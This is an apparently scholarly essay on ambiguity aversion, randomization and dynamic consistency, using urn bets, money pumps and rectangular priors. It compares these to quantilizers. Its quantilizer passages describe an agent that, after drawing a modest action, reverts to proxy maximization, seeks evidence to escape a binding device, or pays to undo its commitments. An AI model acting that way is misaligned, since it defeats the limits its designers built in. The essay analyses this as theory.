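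The idea comes from an example by the economist Mark Machina. A box holds 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or purple, in unknown proportions. The first bet pays 100 on red or blue, 200 on green and nothing on purple. The second pays 100 on red, 200 on blue, 100 on green and nothing on purple. Akita and Nakamura consider it natural to prefer the first bet, because it depends only on how the green and purple balls divide, and they cite an experiment in which people did prefer it. Most models of ambiguity, including MEU, cannot produce Machina's full pattern of choices.

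In their model the agent selects its own set of priors M from a collection of feasible sets, and pays a cost c(M) that is higher for narrower sets. An early coin is worth

max over M of {Σ ρ(f) · [min over p in M of E_p(f)] − c(M)}.

They suggest that the agent might be thinking hard enough to rule out some priors, or talking itself into optimism. Either way, the agent can choose M to suit a single bet, but with a coin it must use the same M for every bet that might come up. The value of the coin is therefore at most the average value of the bets.

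In one example, an agent can adopt any range of width ½ for the probability of an event, without penalty. For a bet on the event, it adopts the range from ½ to 1 and values the bet at ½. For a bet against the event, it adopts the range from 0 to ½ and also values the bet at ½. No single range gives ½ for both bets, and the agent values an early coin toss between them at only ¼. If the agent never faced an early coin toss, nobody could distinguish it from an expected-utility maximizer who considers the event 50% likely.

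This formula applies to any urn, but its motive does not. Bets on red and black from the same urn depend on the same draw, so tossing a coin to choose between them adds no new ambiguous event. Akita and Nakamura accept that the special role they give to early coins does not apply to the two-colour urn, and they leave the question of where their model is realistic to future experiments. The case against early coins is strongest for unrelated bets, which also hedge each other less well.

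### What it means for the coin to be independent

One can also treat the coin as part of the uncertain state, which gives four states: heads and red, heads and black, tails and red, and tails and black. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, showed that an agent whose beliefs are capacities may strictly prefer to randomize in the Anscombe–Aumann framework, but will not in a theory like Savage's, where the coin is part of the state. The agent is then indifferent to randomizing unless it strictly prefers one of two randomizing devices with the same probabilities.

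The urn shows how this can happen. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for heads, 0.2 for heads and red, 0.2 for tails and black, and 0.7 for "heads or black". Both orders of evaluation agree on these numbers. Ambiguity aversion in this theory usually means that the capacity v is convex, so that for any events A and B,

v(A) + v(B) ≤ v(A or B) + v(A and B).

Let A be the event that the coin matches the ball, and let B be heads. The inequality gives v(A) + 0.5 ≤ 0.7 + 0.2, so a match has a weight of at most 0.4. Applying the inequality to the two ways of matching, which cannot both happen, gives a weight of at least 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The weight is therefore exactly 0.4, the same as for a bet on red, so the agent gains nothing by using the coin.

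Klibanoff (2001), in *Stochastically Independent Randomization and Uncertainty Aversion*, proposed a preference-based test of whether a randomizing device is independent of everything else. He showed that if an agent has Choquet preferences that are uncertainty averse in Schmeidler's sense, and those preferences pass the test, the agent must be an expected-utility maximizer. He concluded that one should not use such preferences in settings that allow independent randomization.

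We can locate the source of the trouble in MEU by writing down which joint distributions of coin and ball the agent considers possible. In one set, the chance of red can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 but is the same after heads and after tails. In a larger set, the two chances can differ, and each can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The coin is fair under every prior in both sets.

| The agent wins if | Worst case, same chance of red after heads and tails | Worst case, chances may differ |
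|---|---|---|
| The ball is red | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The coin lands heads and the ball is red | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The coin lands heads or the ball is black | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The coin matches the ball | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The two sets differ only in the probabilities they allow for the match. The larger one includes a prior under which red has probability 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails, so the coin tends to select the losing bet. Someone who is sure that the coin has nothing to do with the urn should exclude that prior. An MEU agent can do so, but the agent with the convex capacity can't, because it behaves exactly like an MEU agent with the larger set. Eichberger and Kelsey's result therefore shows that a fair coin is not enough for randomization to help, but it gives an MEU agent no reason to doubt a coin that it knows to be independent.

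### What an adversary can observe

The larger set of priors also describes an opponent who fills the urn after seeing the coin, in which case the toss guarantees only 0.4. The coin-first formula applies to any mixture if the hidden state can depend on the result of the toss. Mixing then gains nothing, because the formula averages the worst-case values of the options, and an average is never higher than the best of them. The guarantee of 0.5 holds only if the opponent must choose the state without knowing the result.

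An opponent may also get partial information about the coin. Suppose it sees a signal that is right with probability a, where a is at least ½, and fills the urn against the bet it expects. The agent wins with probability 0.4 if the signal is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, so the toss is worth 0.6 − 0.2a. A signal that is right 55% of the time lowers this to 0.49, the value of the ticket, so even a slightly predictable random device can lose much of its advantage.

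A quantilizer can lose more if an adversary assigns costs after seeing which action it has drawn. In the problem with ten actions, the adversary would put all 5 units of cost on the drawn action. Drawing from the top three would then guarantee 9 − 5 = 4 on average, while always taking action 10 would guarantee 5. Quantilizing is the best reply only if the hidden costs are fixed without knowledge of the draw.

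Timing matters less than these dependencies. If an opponent fills the urn on Tuesday, an agent that tosses the coin on Monday and keeps the result secret is as safe as one that tosses on Wednesday. Waiting is just the easier way to keep the result from the opponent. In the 90-ball example, Ke and Zhang's value of 0.45 is the right guarantee if the experimenter sees the toss and then chooses the last ten balls to hurt the agent. If the experimenter chooses them without knowing the result, the agent wins half the time whatever the urn finally contains.

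Monet and Vergopoulos find it difficult to think of a general argument for either order, but there is one for an agent that wants a guarantee. When the coin can't affect the ball, 0.5 is the true chance of winning under every prior, and 0.4 is the chance under priors the agent has no reason to hold. This applies to Raiffa's version, where the ball has already been drawn. But even there the agent sees the coin before the ball, and it may still prefer the ticket to the bet the coin selects.

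## Whether a worst-case agent will act on the coin's result

After the coin lands heads, the agent with the urn of 40 to 60 red balls is supposed to bet on red. To an MEU agent, that bet is worth 0.4, the ticket is worth 0.49, and a fresh toss, if allowed, is worth 0.5. The agent therefore ranks the bet on red last of the three, and after tails it would rank the bet on black last.

### Tossing again

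An agent that reapplies its rule to its current options after the coin lands will toss again. The second toss leaves it with another bet worth 0.4 and the same reason to toss a third time, so it never bets. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) describes this regress for lotteries with known odds. The decision maker is indifferent between two lotteries but prefers a fair coin toss between them, and once the coin lands she seems to prefer tossing it again. The problem is worse if she ranks one lottery below the other, because she will refuse the lower one whenever the coin selects it.

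That harder case can also arise with the urn. If the black prize is worth 0.8, the best mixture guarantees about 0.44 and selects black five times out of nine. A bet on black alone is worth 0.32, and a bet on red alone is worth 0.40. So if the coin selects black, the agent would rather bet on red, even with no ticket and no second toss.

Limiting the number of tosses ends the regress, but the agent still won't follow the plan. Suppose it can toss at most three times. After the third toss, it can choose only between a bet and the ticket, and it takes the ticket. An agent that foresees this knows that the third toss is worth only 0.49 and that the first two are therefore worth no more, so it may as well take the ticket at the start.

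Without the ticket, the agent would act on the last toss. After heads, it would be indifferent between red and black, at 0.4 each, and would have no reason to depart from its plan. An agent that reconsiders after a toss will still act on the result if the options the coin selects among are then tied for best.

### Three conditions that conflict

Dynamic consistency requires the agent to keep preferring the bet on red after heads. In the theory of choice over time, *consequentialism* means judging the remaining options only by what can still happen. After heads, a consequentialist agent therefore ignores its earlier plan and what would have happened after tails, and compares the bet on red with the ticket as if it had never tossed a coin.

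Bade's Theorem 2 makes the conflict precise. She assumes that the agent regards a plan that uses the coin as equivalent to a mixture with the same known odds. Such an agent can't meet all three of these conditions:

- It is strictly ambiguity averse, so it sometimes prefers a mixture of two equally good acts to either act.
- It is fully dynamically consistent, so it carries out any plan that was best beforehand, whatever signal or coin result it sees.
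- It treats the coin as strongly independent, which means that no result ever changes its ranking of bets on the world, whatever plan it had adopted.

The proof relies on the same conflict over the ticket that arose with Raiffa's objection. After heads, the bet on red must rank at least as high as the ticket under the second condition, but below it under the third.

The argument requires an option that, like the ticket, is better than one of the bets but no better than the toss. Whenever an agent strictly prefers a mixture to the acts in it, someone could offer a ticket with a value in between, so any such agent could face the conflict. An agent with a single prior avoids the conflict because learning the result of an independent coin leaves its probability of red unchanged, and this updating is also dynamically consistent.

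An agent could instead stop valuing the early toss at 0.5. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016) showed in *Randomization and dynamic consistency* that dynamic consistency implies indifference to ex ante randomization, although a consistent agent may still strictly prefer some ex post randomization. The urn suggests why a consistent agent would be indifferent to the early toss. If the coin lands first and leaves a bet worth 0.4 either way, the agent has no reason to value the plan at more than 0.4.

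Now suppose the agent buys a slip that wins if the coin matches the ball, and the experimenter shows it the ball before tossing the coin. Whichever colour the agent sees, it then has a known 0.5 chance of winning, which is still better than the ticket. It values the slip at 0.5 both before and after seeing the ball, so it doesn't want to trade. This depends on the agent learning the ball's colour before it sees the coin's result, so drawing the ball early doesn't help if the experimenter keeps it hidden while the agent looks at the coin.

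In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson also question the earlier valuation in a sequential version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn. They doubt the assumption they call Reduction, that a plan is worth the same as a single act with the same payoffs. They argue that an agent that will learn something relevant to its ambiguity before it must choose is in a different position from one that chooses once and waits.

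The four responses below assume an agent that values the toss at 0.5. They differ in whether the agent gives up dynamic consistency, gives up consequentialism, or removes the later choice. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which ambiguity-averse subjects were more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency.

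### A quantilizer that has drawn action 8

In the ten-action problem, the best quantilizer draws evenly from actions 10, 9 and 8. Suppose it draws action 8 and can reconsider. The adversary could have put all 5 units of hidden cost on any single action, so each action on its own guarantees its score minus 5.

| Option after drawing action 8 | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Take action 8 | 3 |
| Take action 9 | 4 |
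| Take action 10 | 5 |
| Draw again from the top three and take the result | 7.33 |

These figures are calculated from the example, not measured on a trained system. As with the urn, an agent that can always draw again never acts. If it can take only single actions, it takes action 10 whatever it drew, so it maximizes the proxy, which quantilizing was meant to prevent. Its guarantee falls from 7.33 to 5, or from about 7 to −490 in the version with 1,000 actions.

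The agent chooses the proxy maximum because all ten actions are equally likely under the base distribution D. A single action a guarantees U(a) − k/D(a), so the agent would accept a lower score for an action that is common enough. If action 10 had a base probability of only 0.05, with the other 0.05 going to action 1, the adversary could subtract 10 from action 10's value. The agent would then still ignore its draw and always take action 9, which guarantees 4.

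This problem arises for an agent that quantilizes to get the best guarantee and then checks, before acting, whether the action it drew provides that guarantee. A quantilizer in Taylor's sense doesn't have this problem, because it samples an action and then takes it.

### Leaving the result to a device

The simplest response is to leave the agent no choice after the toss. The urn agent could give a bookmaker a binding instruction to bet on whichever colour the coin selects. A designer could connect a quantilizer's random draw directly to the mechanism that carries out its actions. The urn agent then gets its guarantee of 0.5 and the quantilizer its 7.33. Dekel and colleagues note that commitment matters in the same way in games. In equilibrium, a player who can't commit to a mixed strategy must want to play every action it might select.

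The agent may need only a simple device. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that someone who values a coin in this way will not want to learn how it landed before settling the bet. If the coin lies under a cup, an instruction to bet on "the colour the coin shows" is still worth 0.5, and the agent would refuse to exchange it for the ticket, but it would accept after looking under the cup. The agent avoids only information that would interfere with its goal.

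A device ensures that the plan is carried out but gives the agent no reason to carry it out. After the coin lands heads, the agent still ranks the bet on red last and would override the device if possible. Someone who already doubts that these preferences are coherent could reasonably count the need for a device as further evidence that they are not.

### Resolute choice

*Resolute choice* means carrying out the plan that was best at the start, even when the chooser later ranks another option higher. In the literature review *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito credits the idea to the philosopher Edward McClennen and illustrates it with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but once she has started she will prefer to continue. A myopic chooser ignores this, starts,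 and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser foresees it and never starts. A resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned.

In the urn problem with a ticket and one toss, the myopic agent tosses the coin and then takes the ticket. The sophisticated agent plans from the start to take the ticket. The resolute agent bets on the colour the coin selects.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, reached a similar position with a different argument. He argued that an agent's later preferences can depend on the risks it has already borne, so what might have happened still matters. In Dekel and colleagues' formal version, the agent judges a change of mind after the toss as if it had planned that change from the start. For example, it judges taking the ticket after heads as the plan "ticket on heads, black on tails". If 60 balls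 are red, that plan wins with probability ½ · 0.49 + ½ · 0.40 = 0.445.

| Choice after heads, or after drawing action 8 | The plan it amounts to | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | Red on heads, black on tails | 0.50 |
| Take the ticket | Ticket on heads, black on tails | 0.445 |
| Toss again | Red with probability ¼, black with probability ¾ | 0.45 |
| Take action 8 | Actions 10, 9 and 8 with probability ⅓ each | 7.33 |
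| Take action 10 | Action 10 with probability ⅔, action 9 with probability ⅓ | 6.33 |
| Draw again | Actions 10 and 9 with probability 4/9 each, action 8 with probability 1/9 | 7.11 |

Any change to the plan lowers the guarantee, because the agent began with the best plan available. This also stops the agent from tossing the coin again and again, since a second toss after heads would make the agent three times as likely to bet on black as on red. Bradley and Stefánsson give the same answer for a coin that decides which of two people receives a good. A second toss after heads would give one person an overall chance of ¾ and the other ¼, so the procedure would no longer be fair.

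Resolute choice is troubling because it lets branches that can no longer happen affect what the agent does. Dekel and colleagues show that Machina's approach conflicts with backward induction, in which an agent works out its last choice first and treats what remains of the decision tree as a separate problem. Suppose a resolute agent holds a bet on red because its coin landed heads, and another agent holds the same bet because it was a gift from a friend. They know the same things about the urn, and someone offers them both the ticket. The resolute agent refuses it and the other accepts.

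Bradley and Stefánsson think a past chance can justify this kind of difference when fairness is at stake, because each person benefited from having a fair chance and abandoning the result would take that benefit away. They find no such lasting gain in the three-colour Ellsberg problem, and say that being resolute there would mean ignoring a change in what the agent knows. The objection about ignoring knowledge is weaker against the urn agent, because its coin carries no evidence about the urn. But the objection about lasting gain still applies, because the bet on black that offset the bet on red is gone once the coin has landed heads.

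A resolute agent can reply that agents who reconsider never guarantee themselves more than 0.49. That is a good reason to want to be resolute before the toss, but it doesn't improve the bet on red afterwards. Acting on the result is harder to defend in the quantilizer's case because the gap is larger. It would mean taking an action that could be worth as little as 3 when another was certain to be worth at least 5.

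### Sophisticated choice

*Sophisticated choice* means foreseeing one's later choices and adopting only plans that one will carry out. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) develops a theory of it based on Robert Strotz's consistent planning, in which one chooses the best plan among those one will follow. The urn agent foresees that it would not bet on red after heads, so it settles for the ticket, with a value of 0.49. The quantilizer foresees that it would not take action 8, so it settles for action 10, with a value of 5.

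In Siniscalchi's own example, the agent learns something about the ball itself. An urn holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. The agent can take a safe option that pays ½ on amber or blue and 1 on green, or a bet that pays 1 on green and, if the ball is not green, then lets the agent choose between betting on amber and on blue.

At the start, the best plan is to take the bet and later choose blue. This plan wins if the ball is blue or green, so it is worth ⅔ under every prior. But once the agent learns that the ball is not green, it values a bet on amber at ⅓ and a bet on blue at 0, so it would choose amber. At the start, taking the bet and later choosing amber is worth only ⅓. A sophisticated agent therefore takes the safe option, which is worth ½, although it would rather commit to blue.

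Siniscalchi showed that an observer can detect sophistication from preferences among whole decision trees. The agent is indifferent between having both colours to choose from later and having only amber, but strictly prefers having only blue to either. These preferences show that it expects to choose amber if it can. Earlier writers had treated consistent planning as a game between a person's successive selves, but Siniscalchi's account does not rely on such selves.

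The urn agent should also prefer fewer options. If nobody offered the ticket after the toss, the agent would then be indifferent between red and black, and it could break the tie by following its plan. Removing the ticket would therefore raise its guarantee to 0.5. Removing action 10 alone would not make the quantilizer stick with action 8 after drawing it, because it would take action 9 instead. Someone would have to remove both 9 and 10.

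Sophisticated choice gives clear predictions, but it can leave the agent worse off. The urn agent accepts a 0.49 chance of winning for either colour of ball, although only its own later preferences prevent it from following a plan that gives 0.5 for either colour. Siniscalchi also discusses a result that critics often call paradoxical, in which a sophisticated agent turns down free information because doing so limits its later options. He argues that this is reasonable once one considers preferences among decision trees, since the agent is committing itself in advance.

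### Consistent about signals but not about coins

Bade proposes a compromise that she calls dynamic semi-consistency. A semi-consistent agent follows through on plans that depend on signals about the world, but the coin's result doesn't change how it ranks bets on the urn.

She treats signals differently because an agent that drops its plans after any kind of news can be worse off for having heard it. In her example, an event has a known 3/5 chance, and the agent may bet for or against it or take a ticket worth slightly less than ½. The agent then sees one of two signals whose meaning depends on a ball drawn from an urn of unknown composition. The first signal appears if the event happened and the ball is yellow, or if the event didn't happen and the ball is black. The second appears otherwise.

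After either signal, the agent no longer knows how likely the event is, so it may well take the ticket. It would have done better to ignore the signal and bet on the event. A semi-consistent agent avoids this mistake because it carries out the plan it made before the signal arrived.

Bade proved that a semi-consistent agent with access to coins randomizes only among plans that were already best on their own. The urn agent therefore takes the ticket, although it would use the coin if red and black were its only options. The quantilizer takes action 10. If action 9 also scored 10, the quantilizer would randomize between actions 9 and 10 and guarantee 7.5, but it would leave out action 8, even though including it would raise the guarantee to 7.67.

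Another of Bade's examples shows the same kind of loss when the ambiguity comes only from a signal. Two events are equally likely. A correct guess pays 21, a wrong one pays nothing, and the agent can take 10 instead of guessing. With probability 0.7 the signal reveals which event happened, and with probability 0.3 it leaves the chance of each event between ⅓ and ⅔. In the unclear case, either guess guarantees only 7, so the semi-consistent agent takes the 10, although guessing by a fair coin would guarantee 10.5. The agent's overall guarantee is therefore 17.7, compared with 17.85 if it followed a coin in the unclear case.

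Bade offers semi-consistency mainly as a way for ambiguity aversion to show up in behaviour, since any choice a fully consistent agent makes is also best for some expected-utility maximizer. It is less convincing as advice. Suppose the coin is very slightly more likely to land heads when the ball is red. The coin then counts as a signal, so the semi-consistent agent bets on red after heads and on black after tails, which guarantees about 0.5. If the coin carries no information, the agent takes the ticket instead. It seems odd that such slight evidence should determine whether the agent follows the coin.

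### Whether the agent would bind itself

Before the toss, an agent that values the coin at 0.5 and expects to reconsider would bind itself to the result if the loss of utility were small enough. The urn agent would give up as much as 0.01 of utility for a device that enforces the result, and the quantilizer would give up as much as 2.33. An agent that values an early coin at only 0.4 would give up nothing, because it sees no gain in following the coin.

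Binding itself to the coin's result can lower an agent's chance of winning if evidence might arrive after the toss. Suppose that, with known chance π, someone will tell the agent the ball's colour before it bets. A bound agent can't act on this information, so it still wins only half the time. A free agent wins for certain if it learns the colour and otherwise takes the ticket, so its chance of winning is π + 0.49 · (1 − π). This exceeds 0.5 once π is above about 2%.

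A better device would release the agent only if it received evidence about the urn. For a quantilizer, the designer would have to specify in advance what counts as new evidence about hidden costs. That may be hard to do well, because an agent that has drawn action 8 and wants to take action 10 has a motive to find such evidence.

The agent could also change how it will rank its options. It could make itself resolute, or replace its set of priors with a single prior that gives red probability ½. After heads, the modified agent values the bet on red at 0.5, which is more than it values the ticket, so it is willing to place the bet. The quantilizer could adopt the belief that the hidden costs are those an adversary would choose if it had to move first. These costs make actions 10, 9 and 8 equally good, so the quantilizer is willing to take action 8 if it draws it.

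These modifications work only if the agent also adopts a rule for breaking ties. With its new beliefs, the modified quantilizer would be just as willing to take action 10 every time, which would lower its real guarantee back to 5. A small change in its estimates would break the tie and have the same effect. The new beliefs also have to fit the problem. If the black prize were worth 0.8, the urn agent would need a prior of 4/9 instead of ½.

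An agent that could modify itself once for every choice it foresees would do better to compare complete plans from the start. By Bade's Theorem 3, the plan it chose would also be best for some expected-utility maximizer. So in the problems it had foreseen, a worst-case agent that can fully bind itself could behave as though it had always had a single prior.

The agent wants to be bound only until it sees the result. After drawing action 8, the same quantilizer would give up as much as 2 units of utility to be free to take action 10. The agent must therefore be unable to undo any device or modification that binds it. Otherwise, it will give up utility to bind itself and then give up more to free itself.

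## Whether changing plans exposes the agent to loss

Someone who can sell both commitment and release could profit from an agent that would give up utility to bind itself before the toss and more utility to free itself afterwards. The usual test of whether such an agent is irrational is the *money pump*, a series of trades that the agent willingly accepts one at a time and that leaves it where it started, but with less than it had.

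### A money pump with a coin

Suppose the agent with the urn of 40 to 60 red balls owns the 0.49 ticket, and that a fee lowers its utility by the same amount whatever else happens. A trader makes two offers:

1. Before the toss, the trader offers to exchange the ticket for the coin plan (a bet on red after heads and on black after tails) for a fee of 0.005. The agent values the plan at 0.5, so it accepts.
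2. After the toss, the agent holds a bet on one colour, worth 0.4. The trader offers the ticket back for a fee of 0.05. The agent accepts, because 0.49 − 0.05 is more than 0.4.

The agent owns the ticket again but has lost 0.055, however the coin landed and whatever colour the ball is. The trader doesn't need to know anything about the urn and could have charged almost 0.1 in total. Ten rounds at the fees actually charged would cost the agent more than the ticket is worth.

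An expected-utility maximizer values at least one of the two bets at 0.5 or more, so it might accept the second offer after heads or after tails, but not after both.

The quantilizer that reconsiders its draw has the same weakness. In the ten-action problem, it would pay 1 to replace "always take action 10", which guarantees 5, with a draw from the top three, which guarantees 7.33. If it then draws action 9 or 8, it would pay another 0.5 to take action 10 instead. It always ends up taking action 10, as it originally planned, after paying 1 or 1.5.

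Both pumps work only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. If the urn agent foresees both offers and how it will respond, it declines the first trade because it knows it would end up with the ticket again, minus 0.055. It needn't be certain that the second offer will come. If it gives that offer probability β, the coin plan is worth β · 0.44 + (1 − β) · 0.5, minus the first fee, which is less than the ticket is worth if β is above about 8%.

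The agent loses only if it is also free to change its mind. A resolute agent, or one with a device that places the bet, makes the first trade but not the second. The trader then loses 0.005 on average, having exchanged a plan that wins half the time for a ticket worth 0.49 and a fee of 0.005.

Finally, the trader has to control the offers, withdrawing the ticket before the toss and offering it again after the agent has seen the coin but before the bet is settled. If nobody offers it again, the agent bets as planned and wins half the time. These are demanding conditions, and an agent with any memory would probably stop after a round or two. The pump shows that something is wrong with an agent that values the toss at 0.5, judges each later choice afresh and never looks ahead, but not which of the three habits to drop.

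### A signal that makes the agent worse off

A signal about the world can cause the same loss without a coin. In Bade's example, an ambiguous signal leads the agent to give up a bet on an event with a known chance of 0.6 and take the ticket. The signal is L if either the event happened and the ball from the urn is yellow, or the event didn't happen and the ball is black. Otherwise, the signal is R.

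Bade does not say what the urn might hold, so suppose that between 30 and 70 of its 100 balls are black. If b is the share of black balls, then

P(event given L) = 0.6 · (1 − b) / [0.6 · (1 − b) + 0.4 · b],

and the formula for R swaps b and 1 − b.

| Black balls in the urn | Chance of the event before the signal | After signal L | After signal R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
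| 70 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Before the signal, a bet on the event is worth 0.6 under every prior. After either signal, in the worst case, that bet is worth only 0.39 and a bet against the event is worth 0.22, so the agent takes the ticket.

Statisticians call this *dilation*, meaning that the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the observation turns out to be. The coin has this effect too. Before the toss, the chance that the coin plan wins is exactly 0.5, and after either result it is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Bade describes such learning as forgetting, since the agent goes from a definite probability to a vague one.

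If the agent makes a mistake, it is to treat each signal separately. As the table shows, it guards against an urn with 70 black balls after L and one with 30 after R. The real urn can't be both, and no single urn makes the event unlikely after both signals.

Dilation alone is not enough to change the agent's choice. If the urn held 40 to 60 black balls, the bet on the event would still fall in value, from 0.6 to 0.5, but the agent would keep it. To prefer the ticket whichever signal arrives, the agent must think that the share of black balls could be above about 61% and could also be below about 39%.

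With the wider urn, a trader can run a second money pump. The agent pays 0.05 to exchange the ticket for a bet on the event, sees the signal, and pays another 0.05 to get the ticket back. An agent that foresees its reaction to the signal avoids this, but it would pay up to 0.11 (the difference between 0.6 and 0.49) not to see the signal, so the trader can charge it for withholding the signal instead. An expected-utility maximizer would never pay to avoid free information, because it can look at the information and still act as it would have without it.

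### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, treat results like these as a reason to reject ambiguity aversion. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept that it can be rational to avoid information and to let irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision, which most economists would consider absurd.

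Their example of aversion to information uses an urn with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow. The agent can bet immediately on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", or it can first learn whether the ball is yellow, win if it is, and otherwise bet on black or red. With a prize worth 1, an MEU agent values "red or yellow" at ⅔ and "black or yellow" at ⅓. But as with Siniscalchi's amber, blue and green balls, the agent would bet on black once it learned that the ball is not yellow, so waiting would give it the "black or yellow" bet. If it foresees this, it bets on "red or yellow" immediately and does without the information.

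One defence is that people often restrict their own later choices, as when a smoker throws away her cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the smoker has to work around a physiological addiction, whereas a set of priors is a mental construct that someone can change if it leads to embarrassing choices. They suggest that people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a rule of thumb by treating the experimenter as an opponent.

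Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answered that the agent in this example is not avoiding information as such. The two options differ both in what the agent learns and in which of its preferences will govern the later choice. A test for a dislike of information would have to vary what the agent learns while keeping the governing preferences fixed. He compares inferring such a dislike from this example to inferring a taste for risk from someone's choice of an even chance of 10 over a sure 2, when she may want the higher average.

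If an agent could commit itself to any plan, information would never hurt, since one available plan would be to ignore it. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example it wouldn't help either, because every plan gives the same payoffs with the information as without it. Siniscalchi therefore changes the example so that without information the agent must choose between "black or yellow" and red alone. Its best choice is then worth ⅓. With the information and the power to commit, it could choose a plan that wins on red or yellow, which is worth ⅔. Without that power it would bet on black again and gain nothing from the information.

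He also denies that the agent should be embarrassed. He argues that theorists should study only the preferences a person keeps after thinking them over, and that if those preferences are still dynamically inconsistent, pointing this out is no further criticism. He does agree with his opponents that agents who lack foresight behave irrationally, because their behaviour can leave them with strictly dominated outcomes, as happens in the pumps.

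This is a good answer to the charge that the agent dislikes information, because refusing the signal is sensible given what the agent will later prefer. But someone still deciding whether to adopt a worst-case rule can't take those later preferences as given, so for them the loss of 0.11 is one of the rule's disadvantages.

Siniscalchi's paper describes a trade-off among three things a theorist would like to have: complete freedom in modelling attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. A theory can have any two in full, or all three in part. The proposed repairs differ in which one they give up, and this largely determines whether the agent still has a reason to toss the coin.

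### Rectangular sets of priors

According to Siniscalchi, the most popular way to restore dynamic consistency in applied work is to keep consequentialism and restrict the sets of priors. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that an agent with MEU preferences at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is *rectangular* and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. They present this as the counterpart of a result for expected utility, where consistency requires only that the agent update its single prior by Bayes' rule.

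To check whether a set is rectangular, take the probabilities that any prior in the set gives to the signals. Combine them with the beliefs that any prior would lead to after the first signal, and the beliefs that any other prior would lead to after the second. If every such combination is already in the set, the set is rectangular. The value of a plan is then

V(plan) = min over signal probabilities of Σ P(signal) · [worst-case value after that signal].

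The minimum inside the brackets is taken separately for each signal, so improving the plan after one signal can't make it worse overall. A plan that was best at the start is therefore still best after any signal that had a positive probability.

The urn agent's original set is not rectangular with respect to the coin, because it requires the chance of red to be the same after heads and after tails. Making it rectangular gives the larger set that describes an opponent who sees the coin first. In that set, red can be less likely after heads than after tails, so the coin plan is worth only 0.4. The agent therefore keeps the ticket before and after the toss, and the trader has nothing to sell it. But the agent also has no reason to mix, because it behaves as if the coin and the ball might be connected when it knows they are independent.

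The signal example shows how much knowledge this repair can discard. In the rectangular version of the set, the chance of the event ranges from 0.39 to 0.78 even before the signal. The agent therefore values the bet on the event at 0.39, takes the ticket, and no longer pays to avoid the signal. It wins with probability 0.49, although it could have won with probability 0.6 by betting on the event, whose chance it had been told.

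Ellsberg's pattern of choices can disappear for the same reason. His urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow. Suppose the agent will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. In the smallest rectangular set that contains its priors, the chance of black could be as high as 1, although exactly a third of the balls are black. A bet on "red or yellow" is therefore worth 0 instead of ⅔, and the agent prefers a bet on "black or yellow", which is worth ⅓. It also prefers a bet on black to one on red, so the two preferences match, as Savage's sure-thing principle requires.

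This loss of information is easy to miss. In Bade's example with a prize of 21 for a correct guess, the set of priors is not quite rectangular, though she describes it that way. The two events each have a known chance of ½, whereas a rectangular set would let each chance vary from 0.4 to 0.6. The guarantees she compares are the same for both sets, so her conclusion about those plans is unaffected.

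Rectangular sets can still be reasonable, because they are accurate if the urn's contents can depend on the coin. The restriction is also not unique to the worst-case rule. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found a similar condition for the smooth model in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*.

### Updating that depends on the plan

Another solution keeps dynamic consistency and allows any set of priors, but gives up consequentialism. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, motivate it with an urn of 120 balls, where 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow. The agent learns whether the ball drawn is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red. In one version a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays 1.

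At the start, an MEU agent prefers to bet on black in the first version (⅓ against 0) and on red in the second (⅔ against ⅓). Once it knows that the ball is not yellow, the remaining bets are identical in the two versions. A consequentialist must therefore make the same bet in both, while a dynamically consistent agent must make different ones.

Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the agent updates only some of its priors, and which ones it updates depends on the whole problem and the plan it adopted. One of their rules keeps as many priors as possible while ensuring that the planned choice remains at least as good as the alternatives. In the coin example, an agent using this rule would keep the priors from 0.49 to 0.6 after heads and those from 0.4 to 0.51 after tails. The bet that the coin selects is then worth 0.49, the same as the ticket, so the agent would refuse the ticket if there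 were any fee for it. In the signal example, the agent would exclude urns with more than about 61% black balls after L and those with less than about 39% after R. It would keep its bet on the event and pay nothing to avoid the signal.

Mixing keeps its full value of 0.5 under this repair. The drawback is that the coin flip now changes the agent's beliefs about the urn, even though the flip provides no evidence about the urn.

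Al-Najjar and Weinstein direct their complaint about sunk costs at this kind of agent. Their example again has 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow, with a prize of 10. The agent can pay S in advance to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the agent bets on black or red. For a risk-neutral agent, paying and then betting on red guarantees 6.67 − S on average, while not paying and betting on black guarantees 3.33. The agent therefore pays and later bets on red if S is 3, but doesn't pay and later bets on black if S is 4. Its choice of colour depends on whether it paid S, even though it can't recover that money by the time it bets.

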